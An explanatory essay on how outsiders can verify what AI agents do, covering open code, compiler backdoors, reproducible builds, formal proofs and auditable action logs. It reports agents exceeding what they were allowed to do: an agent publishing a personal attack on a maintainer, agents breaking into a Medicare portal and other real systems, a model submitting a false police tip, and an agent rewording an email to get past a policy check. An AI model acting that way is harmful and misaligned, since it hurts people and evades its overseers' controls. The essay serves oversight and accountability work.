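# Independent verification of what AI agents do in operation

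## AI agents, their operators and what reading source code can show

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through tools, such as sending email, running code or making payments. Independent verification of an agent means that someone who does not control it checks claims about what it did, without relying on the word of whoever runs it. With ordinary software, open-source programmers have long made such checks possible by publishing their code for strangers to read. How much reading the code can reveal about an agent depends on how the agent works and who holds each part of it.

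### How an agent works, and who runs it

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. A model cannot send an email on its own, so the agent software around it carries out such actions in a loop. The software assembles a text containing the task, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and passes it to the model. The model's output proposes an action, such as refunding £60 to a particular card. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the text and passes the longer text back to the model, which proposes the next action. The loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the software reaches a limit, which may take three turns or several thousand.

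Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, use "scaffolding" for whatever structures the calls to a model in this way, such as extra prompts, memory, tools and planning routines. They point out that two agents built on the same underlying system can behave differently because their tools or prompts differ.

Suppose a dental clinic uses an agent to handle bookings and refunds. One company trained the model and another wrote the agent software, so both are developers. A hosting firm runs the agent on its own servers and controls its settings, which makes it the operator. The clinic is the owner because the agent acts on its behalf. A patient who never got her refund and a regulator who takes up her complaint are both outside parties. The operator can in principle see all of the model's inputs and outputs. A payment company sees only the requests that reach it, as Chan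 and colleagues note of tool providers in general. The patient sees only an email, and even the clinic may know little beyond what the hosting firm chooses to show it.

If the agent software is open source and the patient's nephew, a programmer, reads all of it, he learns everything covered by one row of this table and part of what several others cover.

| What shapes the agent's behaviour | In the clinic's case | What the open agent software reveals |
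|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers inside the model, which training fixed | Nothing; they sit in a separate file |
| Agent software | The program that runs the loop | All of it |
| Instructions | "Refund up to £80 without asking" | The default text, if there is any |
| Memory | Notes the agent kept from earlier sessions | The format, without the notes |
| Tools | Calendar, email, payment service | Which tools are possible, not which ones the operator switched on |
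| Permissions | Passwords, spending limits | Where the software checks them |
| The outside world | Patients' emails, replies from the bank | Nothing |
| Random sampling | The chance element in the model's choice of words | The method, without the draw |

### The open-source norm

In 1983 the programmer Richard Stallman announced GNU, a project to write an operating system that anyone could run, study, change and share. The Free Software Foundation, which he founded, soon defined free software by those rights, and its licences made them enforceable. In 1998 the Open Source Initiative adopted much the same criteria under the now more common name "open source". Eric Raymond's essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* made famous the claim that openness also improves quality, because if enough people look at the code, somebody will easily find any given fault.

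Human review of source code can miss serious flaws, as recent findings by AI models show. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries, with little or no prompting. Anthropic wrote that some of the flaws found by a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, had survived decades of human review. By May that model had flagged 23,019 potential vulnerabilities, 6,202 of them with an estimated severity of high or critical, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. The model's severity ratings tended to be too high. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a group of 27 findings in which 14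 had the wrong severity, 13 of them overstated.

Even if the reported number is discounted generously, a great many faults had been present in publicly readable code. Anyone had the right to read it, but evidently too few competent people did. The same right later let new automated tools examine the code without each project's permission, a benefit that the founders of the open-code norm could hardly have planned for. Help Net Security also gives a reason for the wrong severity ratings that matters a good deal for agents. A flaw's severity depends on where and how someone deploys the program, which is hard to tell from source code.

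### From the source to the running program

Careful reading of the source code can show the nephew whether the clinic's agent software requests a person's approval before it calls the payment tool, and whether it keeps a log. He cannot yet conclude that the running program does these things, because computers do not run source code directly. A compiler, itself a program, first translates the source into machine instructions, called the binary.

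Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed how much can go wrong in that step in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). His argument has three stages. The first is a program that prints an exact copy of its own source and can carry any amount of extra material. The second is a compiler written in the language it compiles. To make the C compiler recognize a new symbol for the vertical tab, a programmer first writes the tab's code number, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. The compiled compiler now translates the symbol to 11, so the programmer can replace the number in the source with the symbol, and the number remains only in the binary.

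In the third stage, the attack, Thompson altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password known to him. Anybody reading the compiler's source would notice this, so he added another alteration that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both alterations during compilation. After compiling once, he could remove both from the source, and the corrupted compiler would still put them into every new compiler built from the clean source. Thompson concluded that no amount of "source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code.

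Ken Thompson seems to have really built the compiler backdoor he described. thaliaarchi's *Trusting Trust*, a set of notes relaying forum comments, reports second-hand that a colleague noticed the compiler's binary growing by one byte every time it compiled itself. If the story is right, the evidence was in the binary, where someone reading the source code would not have looked.

Programmers have since developed a practical answer, the reproducible build. The Reproducible Builds project defines a build as reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of the result. An outsider can then compile the published source and compare the result with the distributed program, and any difference needs explaining. *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from the industry security foundation OpenSSF, adds that several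 third parties can agree on the correct result this way.

Making builds reproducible takes patient work, because compilers pick up stray details such as file paths. The team behind the Go programming language had to remove ten sources of variation, according to Nesbitt (2026) in *reproducible builds in language package managers*. Andrew Ayer, an outsider, has since checked more than 2,672 builds of the Go tools, and every one matched. In May 2026, Debian, a widely used version of Linux, made reproducibility a condition of entry to its next release. At that point, 23,371 of the packages that do not depend on processor type passed and 414 failed, according to Sibaud (2026) in *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture*.

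A reproducible build does not by itself prevent Thompson's attack, since everyone who uses the same corrupted compiler would get the same corrupted program. David A. Wheeler worked out a remedy in his doctoral dissertation. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source again. If the suspect binary is uncorrupted, the second binary should match it bit for bit. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to have corrupted both compilers in the same way.

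People who make such comparisons usually exchange hashes rather than whole programs. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file, commonly 256 bits long whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and there is no practical way to find two different files with the same hash. A hash can also show that a document existed by a certain date without revealing its contents. On its public dashboard of security findings, Anthropic (2026) posts a dated hash of a finding first and reveals the finding once the maintainers have had time to fix the problem. Anyone can then hash the revealed text and compare the result with the posted hash to confirm that the same text, word for word, existed on the earlier date.

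A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a key. The signer generates two linked numbers, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The signer uses the secret number to compute a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the public number can check whether the signature matches the file. Forging a signature without the secret number is not feasible. A valid signature does not show that the file's contents are true, because the hosting firm could sign a false account of the clinic's refunds and the signature would still pass the check.

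All these comparisons assume that the checker has the program. The patient does not, because the clinic's agent runs on the hosting firm's servers and she receives only its messages. The firm could publish one version and run another. Some licences, such as the GNU Affero licence, require anyone who runs a modified program over a network to offer its users the source code, but a user still cannot check that the machine answering her is running that code. That check needs attestation, a signed statement, usually made by hardware, of which software is running on a machine.

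### Proofs about code

Formal verification is the strongest method available to a checker who has the code. It states a property in mathematical terms and proves that the property holds for every input within stated bounds, whereas testing tries only some inputs. Until recently, such proofs took experts years, and few programs had them.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes machine-checked proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on generated inputs to look for crashes. They turned each test's expectation into a mathematical statement that, for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude then wrote the proofs, and the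 core of the Rocq proof checker checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work covered 239 entry points and took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that it also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and that the proofs total about 180 million lines.

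Nobody needs to read all 180 million lines. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it does not matter if an AI model writes nonsense, because the proof checker, a small program that is itself verified, rejects any invalid proof. The stranger only has to run the checker and read the claims. For Google researchers' proofs for the messaging app Signal, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports 6.5 million lines of proof resting on about 26,000 lines that a reader has to trust, or one for every 250 lines of proof. Both projects work on compiled code, which makes Thompson's attack much less of a threat. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that a similar proof for a complete Linux program removes the need to assume that the compiler is free of bugs. The proof checker is itself a compiled program, however,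 so Thompson's attack could still apply to it.

The guarantees are narrow, however. Anthropic's cover a single-threaded program in a simplified model of one processor type and of Linux. OpenNET lists threads, dynamic linking (the loading of shared code at run time) and misbehaving hardware among the exclusions. A library's proof could still hold if the library returned wrong answers without crashing. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, would like people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead name the properties proved, since an error in the definitions, the machine model or the prover can invalidate the whole claim.

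The head of Anthropic's coding tool had Claude translate the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, into formal mathematics, which led to 16 fixes. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification firm, accept that the bugs were real but deny that such an exercise settles whether the code is correct.

Someone could plausibly prove that the clinic's agent software never sends a refund above £80 without a person's approval. Such a proof would be useful because it would hold whatever the model proposed. Proving that the agent refunds the patients who deserve it would be much harder, because no one has a mathematical definition of "deserve" and the choice comes from the model's weights, not from lines of code that someone could reason about.

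### Open weights

Some developers let anyone download the weights of their models. Open weights alone don't make a model fully open source. In a guide for the European Open Source AI Index, Blankvoort (2025) also requires published training data, training code and clear documentation. He gives the example of LAION-5B, a public image collection that allowed outsiders to audit the material used to train many major image models. This kind of openness helps answer questions about how a model was made, such as whether its makers used copyrighted work.

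It helps much less with a particular run. Weights are billions of numbers, and they contain no readable rule for late cancellations. Someone who has them can run the model and watch. At each step the model assigns a score *s* to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T), where the sum runs over all tokens j

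It then usually draws a token at random in those proportions. A low setting of the temperature, *T*, makes it draw the most likely token almost every time, and a higher setting gives the others more of a chance. Small chances add up over a long run. If an agent takes 100 actions and each has an independent 99% chance of being the usual one, it follows the usual path from beginning to end only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). One unusual action brings back a different result, which changes the text that the model works from for the rest of the run.

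Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, though rounding differences between machines can still change the output when two options are almost equally likely. It doesn't address the other rows of the table. The operator may have trained the model further after downloading it or changed the instructions, and the patients' emails aren't public. A researcher with the same model and software could estimate how often such an agent refuses refunds under conditions she sets up. To learn whether it refused this patient's refund in March, and what information it had at the time, she needs evidence that someone kept of that run.

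## The case for extending inspection from code to actions

Anyone who wants to check the clinic's refund needs a record of the run, and at present the hosting firm decides whether to keep one and who may see it. For programs, the open-source movement answered a similar question by making disclosure the norm. The argument for carrying that norm over to what agents do has four premises:

1. Open code earns trust because outsiders can test claims about it.
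2. An agent's code does not fix its conduct.
3. The reasons for inspecting code therefore apply to actions too.
4. Outsiders can inspect actions at an acceptable cost and without too much harm.

If these premises are right, agents' actions should be inspectable, meaning that an outside party can examine them and test claims about them. However, some of the premises are weaker than others.

### The faults that everyone missed

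Critics of open source often cite Heartbleed and XZ. Heartbleed was a fault in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. A stranger could send a server a short "heartbeat" message, overstate its length, and get back up to 64 kilobytes of the adjacent contents of the server's memory, sometimes including passwords or secret keys. The code that failed to check the stated length against the actual length was public from early 2012, but nobody reported the fault until 2014.

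XZ is a compression library found in most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent about two years winning its maintainer's trust, then in early 2024 added a backdoor that could have let an attacker into many servers. The payload was in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release packages but not in the public repository, where people would normally read the code.

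Both cases count against Raymond's claim that faults come to light easily if enough people look, as do the old flaws that AI models have recently found. But the premise above requires only that outsiders *can* test claims, and with OpenSSL they could. Anyone could study the fault, check the repair or search for similar faults without permission, whereas users of a closed program would have had to take the vendor's word. It is hard to say whether open programs have fewer faults overall, since outsiders can't easily count the faults in closed ones.

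The XZ backdoor came to light because Andres Freund, a programmer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should, and traced the delay to the library. He began with the behaviour of a running program and turned to the code afterwards. *The right thing for the wrong reasons* (2022), an essay by a self-described passionate supporter of software freedom, argues that source code is critical for users' autonomy, but that people can evaluate a program's security and understand its runtime behaviour without it. According to the copy of the essay on PrivSec.dev, a checker can watch the program's requests to the core of the operating system, capture the data it sends over the network, or take a core dump, a snapshot of its memory while it runs or when it crashes. Encryption makes the network data harder to read, and tracing the program's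 execution at the same time can help, though it isn't easy.

These methods generally need the program to be on a machine the checker controls, which was true for Freund but is not for the clinic's patient. Still, they suggest that trust in open code comes from being able to test it, and that reading the source is one of several ways to do so. Heartbleed also shows that a right to inspect achieves little unless competent people use it.

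### How much the code settles

*What Agentic AI Asks of Open Source Strategy* (Jiménez Santamaría, 2026), an article for the Linux Foundation, notes that nobody can audit a model's reasoning line by line as they would conventional software. Many companies have an open-source office, which has traditionally dealt with matters like licences and dependencies. Colleagues now ask it what an agent actually did and whether anyone can audit those actions later.

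The article also points out that code still matters to an agent's conduct, because the software around the model can enforce firm limits, like the clinic's £80 cap on unapproved refunds. Action records, which are stored accounts of an agent's actions detailed enough to reconstruct them, are meant to cover everything that happens within those limits.

Inspecting code can reveal some conduct without showing its effects. Trestman, in *Open Watchbot Transparency*, an undated working draft, imagines a healthcare application in which a perfectly fair model generates 100 treatment plans for each patient and a second model picks one that is cheap enough. An audit of the first model would find nothing wrong. Someone with the application's code and prompts could spot the arrangement, but they would need the plans to learn whether it gave patients worse care, and which patients were affected.

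### Code keeps still and actions don't

The case for inspecting code doesn't automatically extend to actions. People read code to check its maker's claims, to find faults before they cause harm, to learn from it, and sometimes to work out who was to blame. Reading records of actions works very well for checking claims and settling blame. It works poorly for finding faults in advance, because an action is finished by the time anyone can read about it, though a reader may still catch a recurring fault before it does more damage.

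Code is also static. A released version doesn't change and is easy to copy, so what one good reader discovers about it holds for everybody who runs it. But the clinic's agent takes new actions every day, and its actions in March are only a sample from which to estimate how it will act in April. Suppose the agent mishandles one refund in 1,000, at random. A checker who reads *n* refunds has a 1 − 0.999ⁿ chance of seeing at least one mishandled refund, so she has to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance.

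A programmer who publishes source code gives away her own work, but publishing a transcript can give away other people's information. A transcript is the text of an agent's run, with its inputs, outputs and tool calls. In the clinic's case, it would contain patients' names, complaints and bank details, which aren't the hosting firm's to share.

"Publish everything and let anyone look" is a sensible rule for code largely because code has neither problem, so I would not extend it to actions.

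 The reasons for inspection do carry over, but they support a narrower rule for actions, under which particular people can see particular records.

### What it costs to look

The best evidence on cost comes from AI companies searching their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, carried out by an AI agent, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth.

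Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. A person spending one minute on each of the 481 million would have needed about 4,000 working years, so a search this large has to be automated.

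That makes the cost look bearable, at least for a large company with its own models. The harm is harder to judge because the company was searching its own files and didn't have to share any patient's bank details with outsiders. The premise about cost and harm seems sound for a checker with limited access and a specific question, but it looks false for publishing everything.

### MJ Rathbun

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a code change to Matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, closed the proposal because, as PC Gamer reported, the issue was open only to human contributors. The agent's account then published a 1,100-word attack on him, accusing him of prejudice and using personal information gathered from the internet.

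The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program, so anybody could read the software. OpenClaw agents have a file named SOUL.md that describes their personality in plain English. The default version is public and invites the agent to edit the file, so readers could tell that an agent's character might drift, but not what this agent's file contained that week.

Most of what outsiders learned came from GitHub, the website where Matplotlib's developers work, which displays the time of each public action. Robert Lehmann, who had read Shambaugh's appeal for help, showed him how to extract the agent's activity. Shambaugh then collected a fuller set of the activity data and posted it online for download. He reports in his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog) that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours without a real break, from Tuesday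 evening to Friday morning, and that the attack appeared eight hours into that period.

This was good verification for a volunteer with no special access, and others can repeat it. The evidence makes it hard to believe that a person was typing everything, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a person ordered the attack. The pattern on GitHub would have looked much the same whether or not the operator had ordered the attack in a single private message.

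The operator came forward anonymously about a week later, calling the agent a "social experiment". The operator said it ran on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything it was doing. The operator also claimed to have sent the agent mostly replies of five to ten words and not to have read the post before it was published. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* notes that the agent was left running for six more days, for unclear reasons.

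None of this is easy to check. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimates the odds of each possibility and gives the evidence for it. The last column of the table adds the kind of record that could show what happened.

| Explanation | Odds | Some of Shambaugh's evidence | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post on its own | 75% | Research and long posts came too fast for a person; the operator's writing looks quite different | A complete log of the operator's messages |
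| The operator ordered the post, or saw it and approved | 20% | The operator is anonymous, apologised half-heartedly and waited six days | The same log |
| A person wrote it, or prompted a chatbot by hand | 5% | No such attack had happened before; people often pose as agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents | The model providers' records |

The 75% covers two possibilities. The operator may have written a combative personality file, or the agent may have made the file more combative by editing it. "Your a scientific programming God!" looks like a person typed it, but other lines look model-written. The operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" was added. A dated history of the file would probably show which happened, and Shambaugh had asked for one before the operator appeared.

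The odds are the judgement of one man, who was the target of the attack. One commenter on his blog thought the post was too different in tone from the agent's usual writing to be the agent's own work. Daniel Feenberg, commenting on Schneier's post *Malicious AI* (2026), objected that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt. The operator did publish the personality file, and a copy on the agent's blog matched it except that the last several lines were missing. But the match does little to confirm the file, because the operator could also post to that blog.

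### Medicare and Philadelphia

Outsiders could clearly see Rathbun's public actions but didn't know who was behind them. In two other cases from 2026, the companies responsible were well known, but the people affected didn't know that an agent was involved.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, OpenAI had an agent researching medical spending. The agent was running internally, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament at a senator's request.

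OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. The first notice came 83 days after the breach, and OpenAI had known about it for at least 29 of those days.

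The prime minister complained that this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

Services Australia could test part of OpenAI's account. In its email, OpenAI described a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and the agency's staff confirmed the weakness. OpenAI also reported no evidence that the model had reached patient-level records or personal information. This claim about what the agent did not do rested on OpenAI's review of its own records, although the company offered to provide supporting evidence.

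Philadelphia police had the full text of a false homicide tip, but nothing in their possession identified the sender as an AI model. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was working through example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages was on a police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form there, indicating that it might have information about a case (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the model submitted the tip.

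Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several kinds of misbehaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic left out the organisations' names and some of the detail, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are decent reasons, but without the missing information readers cannot test the company's judgement that the real-world impact was minimal.

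The delays in the two cases are very similar, and missing records don't explain them. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing runs it had kept. For the first weeks, no one in either case was looking in the right place, and after that, OpenAI was slow to notify the right people.

### Open code and inspectable actions come apart

Rathbun ran on open software, OpenClaw, but the decisive part of its conduct, the exchange between agent and operator, was not public. People could inspect 59 hours of its activity because GitHub displayed it, and GitHub would have done so even if the software had been secret. Conversely, Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models closed but prepared transcripts of their conduct for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An operator can open an agent's software without opening its conduct to inspection, or the reverse, and a company that advertises an "open"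 agent has so far promised only open software.

Vitalik Buterin is a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In a 2025 essay on his own site, *The importance of full-stack openness and verifiability*, he argues that people increasingly depend on digital technology for their health, money and votes, and that they should be able to check it at every layer, from the chip to the application. He thinks publishing a design is not enough if users can't confirm that their device follows it. He accepts that making technology verifiable in this way would be expensive and would start with the uses where security matters most.

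One of his examples is surveillance cameras in public places. Their design would be open, and members of the public would have a legal right to take apart a randomly chosen camera to check that it matched. University computing clubs could do this as an exercise. The idea is attractive because a few random checks by strangers can keep the owner of thousands of cameras honest. It works less well for the clinic's agent. The public can't easily get to its servers, and even an inspection that found exactly the right software on them would not show why a patient didn't get her refund in March. For agents, Buterin's pairing needs records of actions as a third element.

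### Three forms the norm could take

The first possible form is a public record, which anyone can read. This comes closest to open source, and GitHub's timestamps show how useful it can be. It suits agents that already act in public by posting, editing shared code or commenting on government consultations. If an agent handles refunds or medical bookings, a public record would expose private details about the people it was meant to protect.

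A second form gives records to the people an action affects. The patient would see the steps that led to the refusal in her case, and Services Australia would see every request the agent sent to its server. This form requires far less disclosure, and the records go to the people with the strongest reason to read them carefully. The patient could also compare the operator's version with receipts, which are signed records of single actions, usually issued by the service that receives the request.

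A right to ask for records only helps people who know they're affected. It would have been useless to the Philadelphia police in August, since they had no reason to ask and didn't know whom to ask. So this form of inspection also needs a duty to notify the people affected. Australia is moving in that direction. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government will set up a regulator and require AI companies to report hacks.

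The norm could also mean access for approved checkers, who see much more than they publish, as financial auditors do. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is an example. While assembling material to share with METR, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first scan had missed. This is a single case, but it suggests that preparing for an outside reader can improve a company's own search. The public still has to trust the checker, and the checker has to trust that the company handed over everything relevant.

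Trestman's open watchbots are meant to have the reach of an approved checker without relying on a small group of people. A watchbot is an AI agent that audits another system against legal, ethical or technical standards. It would read the model's inputs and outputs, examine the application around it, and compare expected consequences with actual ones. Some watchbots would roam the public internet, while others would work inside a company's systems with permission to see private data. Those inside a company would write a detailed report for it and a redacted summary for everyone else. Individuals could have their own watchbots to investigate an insurer's or a bank's agent.

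The watchbots would be open source, and their makers would be independent of the companies under audit, though those companies would help pay for them. Trestman argues that companies should join voluntarily because governments would take too long. The draft leaves open who would be liable when a watchbot misses something, and whether a service would have to pause if no watchbot were available. If it did, an attacker could shut the service down by overwhelming its watchbots.

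Anthropic's use of Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts makes the basic idea look more practical than it might have a few years ago. The harder problem is that a watchbot is an agent too, so even if its code is open, a stranger can't be sure which version is running, just as with the clinic's code. The stranger also couldn't tell from the code whether the watchbot had received all the transcripts.

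## What an outside checker must be able to establish

To verify what an agent did, any checker, whether a watchbot, a regulator or the clinic's patient, needs a stated claim to test against evidence. "Our agents are trustworthy" is too vague to test. Good records could disprove a more specific claim, such as "In March the agent refunded every patient who cancelled at least two days ahead."

Monitoring, by contrast, means watching an agent while it runs to catch trouble early, and it may leave no record for anyone to check. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter on a messaging service, which can delete a harmful message instantly without storing the conversation. Some cloud companies already offer business customers live checks for abuse with no lasting logs. A monitor might have stopped the clinic's agent from wrongly refusing a refund, but if it missed the refusal, the patient would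 have no record to examine in June.

Evaluation before release puts an agent through trial tasks to estimate how it will behave. Chan and colleagues point out that it can't account for later changes, as people train the model further, connect it to new tools or change the software around it. Verification also differs from explanation, which concerns why a model produced a particular output. The patient can establish that the agent broke the clinic's refund rule without knowing why, and a fluent account of the agent's reasons wouldn't show that it followed the rule.

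### An email that disclosed too much

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a record must contain before anyone can reach a defensible verdict on an agent's past conduct. In its main example, a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on a person's behalf. A day later, the recipient complains that the email contained details the company should have kept private. The company has to find out what happened, whether the agent complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

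In a fuller version of the example, the agent first tried to send a different email. A policy check blocked it, the agent reworded it, and a person approved the new version. The table below lists the five actions in such a run, alongside a hypothetical log that omits one and describes another poorly.

| | What happened | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent read a customer's file in the company database | Time and tool, without the query or the data that came back |
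| 2 | The agent looked up a delivery through another firm's service | Time, tool, input and output |
| 3 | The agent tried to send an email and a policy check blocked it | Nothing |
| 4 | An employee approved a reworded email | Time, tool, input and output |
| 5 | The agent sent the reworded email | Time, tool, input and output |

According to Nian and colleagues, a full verdict has five parts: the action, its context, a finding that the action complied with or violated a rule, the responsible party, and a guarantee that nobody has altered the evidence. Each part depends on one condition, for which they give measures.

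| Condition | Main measures | Result for this log |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | Share of relevant actions in the record; average share of the necessary details kept for each recorded action | 4/5 = 80%; (2/4 + 4/4 + 4/4 + 4/4)/4 = 87.5% |
| Coverage of the whole run | Share of phases in the record; amount missing | 3/4 = 75%; one step |
| Decidable rules | Share of rules that the record can settle | 1/2 = 50% |
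| Traceable responsibility | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them | 3/5 = 60% |
| Intact evidence | A scale from 0 (no protection) to 3 (signed) | 0 |

Both measures of recoverable actions are necessary, because a log that listed every tool call but none of the contents would score 100% on the share of actions recorded and close to zero on the details.

The phases here are gathering information (actions 1 and 2), the blocked attempt, the approval and the sending. If the record left out the blocked attempt, the run would look clean, and a checker would not know to ask whether the agent had fixed the problem or merely found wording that got past the check. *Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 post on a European Commission forum, gives another case where context matters, in which an agent is allowed to read, export and delete data. Each call looks harmless by itself,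 but reading, exporting and then deleting data is a familiar way to steal it.

The number of steps missing from a record matters as well as the share of phases it covers, because a record that covers 90% of a run's phases may lack one step or a thousand.

To trace responsibility, the checker follows an action back from whatever carried it out to whoever started it. Suppose the log entries for actions 2, 4 and 5 include the name of the employee who gave the agent its task, but the thin entry for action 1 includes no name. Three of the five chains are then complete. Chains get longer when agents delegate. If one agent passes a task to another, which picks a third party's add-on, which calls an outside service, a log may show only the second agent's call. Even a complete chain doesn't settle blame, because it can show that the employee approved the email at 14:06 but not whether she had a fair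 chance to spot the problem.

The imagined log scores 0 for integrity because it sits in a database table that staff can edit. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. Level 2 links the entries by hashes, so changing one breaks the links after it, and level 3 adds signatures that a third party can check. Nian and colleagues treat integrity as the foundation for the other conditions, since someone could have rewritten an unprotected record to look perfect.

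A run counts as auditable if each of these measures passes a threshold, but Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set the thresholds. The choice matters because a 95% threshold for recorded actions would allow 50 actions to go unrecorded in a run of 1,000, and those could easily be the ones in dispute.

### One missing field

The imagined company has two rules, both of which Nian and colleagues call structural, meaning a machine can check them against a record. The first rule requires a person to approve an email about a customer before it goes out. For the email in action 5, the log has the approved text, the sent text, and the times of approval and sending, so a checker can see that the company followed the rule.

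Under the second rule, an agent that has read health data must remove the patient's name before calling an outside service. The agent called an outside service in action 2, but the log doesn't contain what the database returned in action 1, so nobody can tell whether it was health data. The result is therefore undecidable, written ⊥, a third value alongside "comply" and "violate".

Nian and colleagues state this as a general proposition. Let F(π) be the set of fields that a rule π requires, and let R be all the fields that the record preserves about the steps relevant to that rule. Then the record can decide the rule only if

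F(π) ⊆ R

If even one required field is missing from R, the result is ⊥. This follows directly from what "required" means, and the paper concedes that it isn't a deep result. In practice, ten million more log entries in the same format would not help, because all of them would lack the same field. An operator who wanted to avoid an awkward finding could do so by leaving one field out of the log's format, without falsifying anything.

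The email's recipient instead complained that it disclosed too much information. Nian and colleagues say their framework can't decide whether an agent followed a rule such as "the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer", because that depends on meaning. A person who read the email could often decide in a minute. So a checker needs the text as well as the fields a machine can test.

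Calculating the 80% also requires knowing the true number of actions. The first table lists all five, but a checker who has only the log sees four and can't know there was a fifth. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with phases, where their measure can't by itself distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. These measures therefore suit testing a logging system on staged runs, where the true number of actions is known. In a real dispute, the checker needs a separate count, perhaps from the mail server, or a good reason to believe that no action could have gone unlogged.

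A record is complete if it contains every action it is supposed to cover. Completeness matters most for claims about every action, such as "no email ever went out without approval". A checker needs a complete record to confirm that claim, but a single recorded email without approval disproves it even if the record is incomplete.

### How well agents do at present

Nian and colleagues believe that most deployed agents could not pass such an audit, but their evidence is indirect. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, of which the scanner rated 269 as critical. Almost two thirds concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

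These are security faults, though, and a program with a security hole can still log every call accurately. Some of the 617 findings may also be false positives. Only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When a later version of the scanner examined OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun, automated sorting dismissed 615 of its 680 findings as likely false positives. Most of those 615 arose because OpenClaw is designed to trust its plugins, so the rate may be lower for other software, but the result is still a reason not to rely on the raw count.

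The evidence on delay is more convincing. A program called Aegis sits between the model and its tools. It inspects each proposed call, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed record of the decision. In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the added delay would be too small to notice.

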